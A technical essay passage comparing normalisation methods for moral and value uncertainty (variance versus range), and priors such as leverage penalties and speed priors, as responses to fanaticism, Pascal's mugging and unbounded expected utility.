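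### The argument for variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) judges normalisation methods by a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories with the same credence should have the same influence on the agent's decisions. It rejects range normalisation because that method gives too much influence to theories with only two levels of value.

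In their main example, Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, a lie spans the absolutist theory's whole range, so it is as bad as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. If each life counts as one unit, that is equivalent to 20 billion lives. Sophie should therefore refuse to lie unless it would save about 200 million people. Even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%, she would need to save about 200.

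Variance normalisation can give a more sensible answer, depending on which options Sophie counts. Suppose the utilitarian scores of her options have a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the absolutist theory forbids one option in ten. A lie is then as bad as losing about 333 lives, and with a 1% credence in the absolutist theory she should lie to save four people. If the standard deviation were 10,000 lives, she should lie only to save more than 300 people.

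MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. In one, they represent a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A uniform theory, which ranks all options equally, has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. For the Graded hypothesis, the nearest uniform theory gives every outcome 1.5, and the distance is √5, or twice the standard deviation.

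Other ways of measuring distance lead to other normalisation methods. Using the largest difference on any single option gives range normalisation, and using the sum of the differences gives a method based on the average distance from the median. The paper favours straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but admits that this argument alone doesn't settle the question.

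Their other argument is based on voting power. Starting from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided, they ask how much a theory gains, by its own standards, if its credence rises slightly. They prove that variance normalisation is the only consistent method that makes this gain the same for every theory. If they counted only the chance that the extra credence changes the decision, not how much the change matters, they would instead get a method that equalises the average difference in value between two randomly chosen options. They tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is the best method of this kind because it follows from the version of each argument they find most natural.

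### Which options to count

Calculating the standard deviation requires a measure, which assigns weights to all the options that count. Normalising separately within each decision would be easier because the agent would only need to know the options in front of it. But MacAskill and colleagues show that every method of this kind can lead to cycles, in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Normalising within each decision also treats the decision as equally important under every theory, although a small lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian.

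They therefore normalise across all the decisions an agent might face, weighting them by the agent's original prior so that the scales don't shift as the agent learns. They accept that this makes the method hard to use, because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. They offer it as a standard for correct decisions and leave practical procedures for later.

Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* takes up the same question for an artificial agent, drawing on joint work with the same three philosophers. Armstrong applies the normalisation to policies because an agent controls its policy but doesn't directly control outcomes. Every policy has an expected utility under each hypothesis, and the agent normalises these utilities. If there are finitely many policies and no better measure is available, each policy gets equal weight.

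This makes variance normalisation sensitive to details that don't affect an outcome's value under any hypothesis, such as how many ways there are to reach it. In the table above, suppose the agent discovers three more ways of bringing about outcome 1. If it counts all four equally, both standard deviations change, and outcome 3 beats outcome 1, the previous winner, by 1.49 to 1.47. Range normalisation still chooses outcome 3, because duplicating options does not change the range. An agent using variance normalisation could avoid the problem by making the duplicates share the original option's weight, but it would then have to decide which options are duplicates.

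Irrelevant information can greatly increase a hypothesis's influence. Suppose the agent may face either of two situations, and in one of them it will see 20 coin flips before acting. A policy can specify a different action for each of the million or so possible results. For a policy chosen at random, good and bad actions mostly average out, so the standard deviation of expected utility in that situation falls by a factor of about 1,000. If a hypothesis's utility depends only on that situation, normalising divides it by this smaller standard deviation, and its influence rises about a thousandfold. Armstrong considers this "a big worry", because real agents constantly see irrelevant details, such as the exact colour of a distant star.

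Range normalisation has neither problem, and Armstrong is somewhat surprised that such a crude method has the best formal properties. He prefers a method that sets the difference between the best policy and the average policy to 1, since an agent's job is to improve on acting at random. But this method treats a hypothesis and its opposite differently. In the table, reversing the signs of the Extreme hypothesis would triple its weight. MacAskill and colleagues reject the method for this reason.

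Variance is also more practical to use. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an agent usually cannot search through all its policies, so it may not be able to find the best and worst ones. But it can estimate a variance from a random sample of policies.

### Where normalisation breaks down

Range normalisation needs a highest and a lowest utility. Total welfarism has neither if there is no limit to how many people could exist, and dividing by an infinite range would leave it with no influence. If every hypothesis has a finite range, the normalised functions all fit between 0 and 1, so range normalisation is a way of choosing a common bound, and the same warning about M applies. In Sophie's case, saving four lives uses only one part in five billion of the utilitarian scale, so a theory with a tiny credence can outweigh it.

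Variance normalisation allows unbounded utilities, but only if their variance is finite. This is a stronger condition than a finite mean, since a power-law tail has finite variance only when α is above 2. The biased-coin game, with α of about 1.58, has a finite mean but infinite variance. If the measure over outcomes is the universal prior, no unbounded computable utility function has finite variance, because its square is also computable and unbounded.

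Even when a hypothesis has finite variance, normalising by that variance does not bound the utility of single outcomes. If a hypothesis assigns 1 to an outcome with small weight p and 0 to everything else, that outcome's normalised utility is about 1/√p. An agent that makes 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion policies. Under a hypothesis that values only one sequence of 40 choices, that policy is about a million standard deviations better than the rest. A credence of one in a million is enough for this hypothesis to carry about as much weight as ordinary ones, and with 80 choices it would easily outweigh them. A complexity-weighted prior would not help much if the sequence were as simple as "always yes".

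For a fixed set of policies, variance normalisation makes the sum over hypotheses converge. If the agent gives a policy weight w, the policy's expected utility is within 1/√w standard deviations of the average under any normalised hypothesis. This limit is the same for every hypothesis, so the credence-weighted sum of the differences from the average is finite.

Both methods also discard information about stakes. Suppose one hypothesis counts only humans, another counts each insect as much as a human, and there are a billion insects for every human. The hypotheses agree about the value of a human life, but the range of the second is about a billion times larger, so range normalisation makes a human life count about a billionth as much under it. An agent with equal credence in both would then sacrifice nearly a billion insects to save one person, whereas without normalisation it would sacrifice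 at most two.

Conversely, normalisation magnifies the differences in a hypothesis that barely distinguishes between options. If the hypothesis assigns one option a billionth of a util more than the others, that difference is scaled up to the full normalised range. A hypothesis that assigns every option exactly the same value has no influence.

### Whether normalisation cures fanaticism

MacAskill and colleagues hope that normalisation will prevent a theory with a tiny credence from determining what an agent should do. They imagine an agent that is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining one in a million to a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both theories value a life equally, the agent should not lie even to save billions of people. Giving the theories equal variance would remove the factor of 10^100. They acknowledge the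 objection that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that some theories may involve higher stakes. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal influence reveals how the theories really compare.

Baker accepts that normalisation avoids fanaticism but thinks its drawbacks are too serious. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a mock religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, the agent should devote much more of its time and money to helping the poor, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalisation instead gives the two views equal weight.

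This objection is strongest when the agent normalises separately within each decision. If it normalises across all decisions, Singer's view can still count for more in choices about famine relief, and Dudeism for more in choices about bowling. But their overall influence has to be equal, so the agent cannot represent Singer's view as being about something more important. Baker also concedes a little too much, because normalised theories can still dominate with very small credences, as shown by Sophie's refusal to lie on a credence of 0.000001% and by the hypothesis about 40 choices.

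Normalisation removes the scale s from U = s·r, but r may itself be unbounded if it grows with a quantity in the world that has no upper limit. Under the assumptions of de Blanc's theorem, a value hypothesis with unbounded r gives every policy an infinite or undefined expected utility, so Armstrong's method has no finite numbers to normalise.

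## Restricting the prior so that expectations exist

An agent can also leave its utility functions unbounded and lower the probability of large utilities. For an action's utility to be integrable, the sum

c₁·E|U₁| + c₂·E|U₂| + c₃·E|U₃| + …

has to be finite, where E|Uᵢ| is the action's expected absolute utility under hypothesis i. If the content r always lies between −1 and 1, it is enough that credence times scale has a finite sum. The earlier example with credences of 2^(−i) and scales of 2^i fails this test. With scales of 1.9^i, the products are 0.95^i, which add up to 19.

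### What evidence and mixing do to a finite expectation

An integrable utility stays integrable after any observation D with a positive prior probability P(D). The cases in which D occurs contribute P(D)·E[|U| given D] to the overall expectation of |U|, and the other cases contribute at least zero. Therefore

E[|U| given D] ≤ E|U| / P(D).

For example, a scale s that follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a mean of 2 exceeds 1,000 with probability one in a million. If an agent learns that s exceeds 1,000, this bound limits its new mean to at most 2 million, and the actual new mean is 2,000. The bound does not directly cover an exact measurement of a continuous quantity, because such a measurement has probability zero. But the measurements that would make the agent's expectation infinite must have a total probability of zero, or the original expectation would have been infinite too.

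Uncertainty about the prior is a more serious problem. As earlier examples showed, any nonzero credence in a prior with an infinite mean makes the overall mean infinite. An average over infinitely many priors can also diverge even if each has a finite mean. Suppose s has a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, and the agent thinks its tail index α is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. The mean for each α in that range is α/(α − 1), which is finite, but the average of these means is infinite because they grow too fast as α approaches 1.

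An agent would have trouble noticing that the mean diverges. With s capped at a million, the mean is about 2.9, and raising the cap to 10^80 only increases it to 4.2. Small changes to the prior on α also remove the divergence. If α is uniform between 1.1 and 3, the mean is about 2.6. If α still ranges from 1 to 3 but has density proportional to α − 1, the mean is exactly 2. The agent is unlikely to observe anything that would show which of these priors on α to use.

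An agent that wants finite expectations must therefore give zero credence to some priors that it may consider reasonable. A forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends a similar dogmatism, in which the agent starts extremely confident that nobody is offering it enormous stakes. It argues that results like those of Beckstead and Thomas make such dogmatism the most promising justification for refusing to pay Pascal's mugger. It concedes that an agent whose credences shrink as the stakes grow may still accept some long shots.

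### The leverage penalty

A leverage penalty lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to its stakes. Let K be the complexity of a hypothesis in bits and s the largest absolute utility it assigns to any outcome, and give it a weight of 2^(−K)/s. It then contributes at most

2^(−K)/s · s = 2^(−K)

to the expected utility of any action, however large s is.

Kraft's inequality guarantees that these contributions have a finite sum. Fair coin flips produce a given K-bit program with probability 2^(−K). No series of flips can begin with two different self-delimiting programs, so the programs' probabilities add up to at most 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1, so no fifth program can be added. The total contribution of all hypotheses is therefore at most 1 before the agent rescales the weights to add up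 to 1. Rescaling multiplies every action's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Dividing by s does not guarantee a finite expectation without the factor 2^(−K). If the probability that the stakes exceed t is 1/t, the tail index is 1 and the mean is infinite. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, a probability of 1/(3↑↑↑3 + 1) of saving one more than that, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the sum diverges. If the agent also penalises complexity and specifying 3↑↑↑3 takes 1,000 bits, the first possibility adds only about 10^(−301) expected lives.

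The weight of a hypothesis can't be divided by its largest utility, s, if it has no largest utility. To include a St. Petersburg gamble, the agent would have to treat each possible prize as a separate hypothesis. The prize 2^n would then get a weight of about 2^(−K(n))/2^n, compared with 2^(−n) for a fair coin. The agent would have to believe that long runs of tails are less likely than they are with a fair coin, only because prizes are attached to them.

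De Blanc's theorem does not apply to these weights because they have no computable lower bound. For the same reason, it did not apply to the LessWrong proposal to divide each weight by the predicted utility.

### Why leverage might be improbable

Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested the leverage penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's original 2007 account of Pascal's mugging. He argued that few people can determine what happens to many others. If at most one person controls each person's fate, then in a population of N people, at most N/X can each control the fates of X people. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 1/X chance of having that much control. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for a decision and up to ten decisions to shape each person's fate, which raises the limit to 100/X.

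Yudkowsky also explains why an agent can't assume that opposite possibilities cancel. The mugger might kill 3↑↑↑3 people instead of saving them, but if both outcomes had a substantial probability, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities would determine the decision. To cancel, the probabilities would have to match to an absurd number of decimal places, even though the mugger's words are some evidence about which he will do.

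Complexity and leverage are unrelated reasons for doubt, so Yudkowsky asks whether any single reality could justify both penalties. He imagines a multiverse that contains a universe for every program. Each universe gets 2^(−K) of "magical reality fluid", spread equally over all the elements of its causal structure. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 elements, each element therefore gets only 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's share. He chose the name to mark his own confusion about the idea, and he described the proposal as weak, although he knew of no better one.

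### What the agent can no longer learn

Under a leverage penalty, an agent needs evidence of about s to 1 before it believes that the stakes are s. An agent can get evidence that strong when the stakes are large but ordinary. Yudkowsky estimates that the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that the prior probability of being one of the hundred billion or so humans who could affect all of it is around 10^(−68). Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes deliver around a million bits per second.

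At a googolplex, or 10^(10^100), the penalty becomes too large for any evidence a person could gather to overcome. Someone who takes in a million bits per second by sight for a century receives about 3 × 10^15 bits. Even if each bit had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, together they could not favour a hypothesis by more than about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who tears open the sky to show his powers and still fails to convince his victim that he can save a googolplex lives. The same victim, a physicist, later rejects a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the data, because the theory would allow our descendants to create a googolplex people.

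However, the agent may pay the mugger without believing him. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the agent's probability that he is honest rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to about 10^9/3↑↑↑3, and paying saves about a billion lives in expectation. This expected number would be the same if he had offered 3↑↑↑4 lives, because the number of lives offered cancels out and the result depends only on the strength of the evidence.

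This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to specify, paying saves about 10^(−292) lives in expectation. For paying to save one life in expectation, the agent would need evidence of about 10^301 to 1. It could never get evidence that strong if it thought there was even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it would hallucinate whatever the mugger showed it.

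Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that pays the mugger while considering the payment almost certainly useless. He would prefer the agent to question its prior when it sees strong evidence for something it had thought almost impossible. But an agent that expects to do this cannot consistently hold that prior. Suppose it thinks the sky has a 10^(−12) chance of opening, and expects that it would then give the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest. Its present probability that he is honest must be at least 10^(−15). Yudkowsky accepts the inconsistency, arguing that an agent with limited computing power cannot work out everything its beliefs imply.

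Every prior with a finite mean, not just one with a leverage penalty, makes it very hard to believe in enormous stakes. If s has a finite mean M, the probability that s exceeds t is at most M/t, since otherwise the cases above t would by themselves bring the mean above M. By the rule for conditioning, an agent can then come to consider it at least 50% likely that s exceeds t only if it observes something it had given a probability of at most 2M/t.

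### Does the penalty apply to whole universes?

Hanson's reasoning concerns one agent's influence over others, and it is less clear that it applies to how much value the universe contains. If a universe could hold 3↑↑↑3 people, they could all be making ordinary decisions, such as which sandwich to eat. If they reason alike, each person's choice is in effect a choice for all of them, so every decision has enormous stakes even though nobody has unusual influence.

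Some defenders of unbounded utility don't want to add an artificial penalty. They hope that a better account of how agents find themselves located in a universe will show that long St. Petersburg games are less probable than their short descriptions suggest. Until then, they would ignore 3↑↑↑3 possible lives unless they had the kind of evidence that now supports a future with 10^50 lives. Critics answer that this would not settle what to prefer in thought experiments where the stakes are that large. Those preferences are inconsistent even if no one ever faces the gamble, as the earlier example of a lottery worse than itself showed.

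*More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, a post by Alex Mennen, argues that the penalty fails even in the mugging case if an agent chooses one policy for all its copies. Let N be 3↑↑↑3. In a universe with N copies of the agent, one copy might meet an honest mugger who controls N lives, which favours paying. But a universe with N copies and only impostors is much more likely, and there a policy of paying wastes five dollars for every copy that meets an impostor. There might instead be N² copies, N of which meet honest muggers who each control N lives. That possibility favours paying by a larger margin, but the possibility of N² copies and only impostors outweighs it in turn.

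Mennen likens the result to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. The verdict depends on which possibility the agent considers last. Hanson's argument limits the share of people who have great influence, but gives no reason to expect a finite population, so a utility proportional to population can still have an infinite expectation.

Mennen also considers a finite measure, which assigns each part of the universe a share of a fixed total, similar to Yudkowsky's reality fluid. If value is weighted by this measure and the value per unit of measure is capped, total value is bounded. An agent that thinks its own share is 10^(−100) can then conclude that no mugger controls more than 10^100 times that share. Mennen doubts that physics provides such a measure, and sees no good reason for an agent to invent one and care about some places more than others.

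The penalty also depends on what has value. Hänni notes that it seems to require moral worth to be tied to agency. If a universe contains one agent and 3↑↑↑3 beings that can be happy but never make decisions, the agent is certain to be the one with influence. A mugger could also offer one person a moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as good as an ordinary one, and the number of people affected would be no reason to doubt him.

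Hanson's argument even more clearly fails to support the leverage penalty when the uncertainty is about values. A hypothesis on which one life counts for 3↑↑↑3 units describes the same world as one on which it counts for 1, and puts nobody in an unusual position. The penalty still makes the expectation finite, but for value hypotheses it is a form of normalisation. Credence and scale enter the weighted sum only as a product, so giving U = s·r a weight of 2^(−K)/s leads to the same choices as dividing U by s and giving it a weight of 2^(−K). The penalty therefore shares normalisation's drawback that a hypothesis gets no extra influence on choices when it implies that more is at stake.

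Adding a constant to all of a hypothesis's utilities doesn't change what the hypothesis recommends, but may increase its largest absolute utility and so reduce its weight. The agent could avoid this by measuring s as the difference between the highest and lowest utilities, as range normalisation does.

### Penalising running time

Speed priors penalise hypotheses that take a long time to compute. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed one that assigns a total prior probability of 1/n to all data that take more than about n steps to compute, even by the best method. This tail has an index of 1, so the rule alone does not guarantee a finite mean if value is proportional to running time.

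A closely related prior gives a program of L bits that runs for t steps a weight of 2^(−L)/t. If each unit of value takes at least one step to compute, a program that runs for t steps can produce at most t units. It therefore contributes at most 2^(−L) to the expectation, and the sum over programs converges by Kraft's inequality. Running time here corresponds to s in the leverage penalty. The prior blocks Hänni's construction because a program that simulates a happy life k↑↑↑k times must run for at least k↑↑↑k steps.

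It does not help if the magnitude is only a written number. A program can write 2^n in binary, as a 1 followed by n zeros, in roughly n steps. It needs to specify only n, which takes about log n + 2 log log n bits, so its weight is at least about 1/(n²·(log n)²). If the number is a multiplier on a value function, the program contributes about

2^n / (n²·(log n)²)

to the expectation, and the sum over n diverges. A value hypothesis that gives one life a value of 2^n takes hardly any longer to compute than one that gives it a value of 1.

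But an agent that valued ln s instead of s would now have a finite expected utility, which it would not have under the universal prior. A number with d binary digits takes at least d steps to write, so when each program's weight is divided by its running time, the expected number of digits is finite, and so is the expected value of ln s.

A limit on running time is not enough to guarantee that expectations exist. Teixeira, Matos and colleagues (2009), in *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information*, study a time-bounded version of the universal prior, in which the weight of a string x depends on its shortest program that finishes within a time limit. The limit grows with the length of x, and running time does not otherwise affect the weight. They prove that the Shannon entropy of this distribution diverges, as Tadaki had shown for the universal prior itself.

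The earlier counting argument for the universal prior still works if the time limit lets a program list a string's bits one by one. The strings of length n then contribute at least about 1/(log n)² to the expected complexity, and the sum over all n diverges. The expected string length is infinite for the same reason.

| Prior | One unit of value per step | Value equal to the number written | Value equal to its number of digits |
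|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Time-bounded universal distribution | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 2^(−L) divided by running time | finite | infinite | finite |

An agent with a speed prior can still predict well in many settings. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) considers data from sources that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. For the prior that divides by running time, it proves error bounds that are only a logarithmic factor worse than those for Solomonoff's prior. If the source is deterministic, the number of wrong predictions grows only logarithmically with the length of the data. Comparable guarantees for Schmidhuber's own prior were known only for data drawn from a similar prior.

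Events outside the agent's view are more of a problem. Suppose a program that simulates only what the agent can observe runs 10^60 times faster than one that simulates the whole universe. The agent will consider the smaller universe more probable unless the program for it is more than about 200 bits longer. An agent that cares about distant people might then conclude that they probably don't exist.

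### Smaller sets of hypotheses

An agent can also exclude some hypotheses altogether, one of the responses de Blanc lists. With finitely many value hypotheses, the weighted sum is finite as long as each hypothesis gives a finite expected utility. But if the correct hypothesis is missing, more evidence only moves the agent towards whichever listed hypothesis fits best. Reserving some credence for "something else" does not help the agent choose, because that entry has no utility function.

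A hard cap on s keeps infinitely many hypotheses but rules out every scale above the cap. If r is bounded too, all expectations are finite. But the cap may then determine what the agent does, as the Pareto prior with α = 1/2 showed.

The agent can never learn that the true scale is above the cap, because its prior rules that out, but its designer might notice the mistake. Suppose the cap is 100, a person's true scale is 10,000, and the person makes 100 choices between options that differ by 0.01 in content. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone at the cap would pick the better option about 73% of the time, while this person picks it practically every time. The agent gives a perfect record a probability of at most 2.5 × 10^(−14), but it can only conclude that the scale is close to 100. A designer who saw this poor fit could raise the cap. This works only if the noise level is known, since otherwise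 the person might just be choosing carefully.

A family of priors with lighter tails, recommended earlier as the remedy for regression, does not rule out any scale, but it determines how much evidence the agent needs before it believes in a large one. The following table shows how many bits of evidence would raise the probability of a scale above a million, or above a trillion, to about 50%.

| Prior on s | Mean | Above 10^6 | Above 10^12 |
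|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | 22 bits | 44 bits |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2 | 40 bits | 80 bits |
| Lognormal, median 1, standard deviation of one order of magnitude | 14 | 30 bits | 109 bits |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.4 million bits | 1.4 trillion bits |
| Any prior capped at 1,000 | at most 1,000 | impossible | impossible |

The Pareto and lognormal priors let the agent learn about large scales if it can get evidence about scale. The exponential prior is almost as rigid as a cap.

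A lighter-tailed family keeps the mean finite only if the agent is confident enough about the family's parameters. Suppose ln s is normal with mean 0 and variance v, so that the mean of s is e^(v/2). If the agent gives v an exponential prior with mean 1, the overall mean of s is 2. If the prior on v has mean 2, the overall mean is infinite, even though a variance of 2 means a standard deviation of only about 0.6 orders of magnitude.
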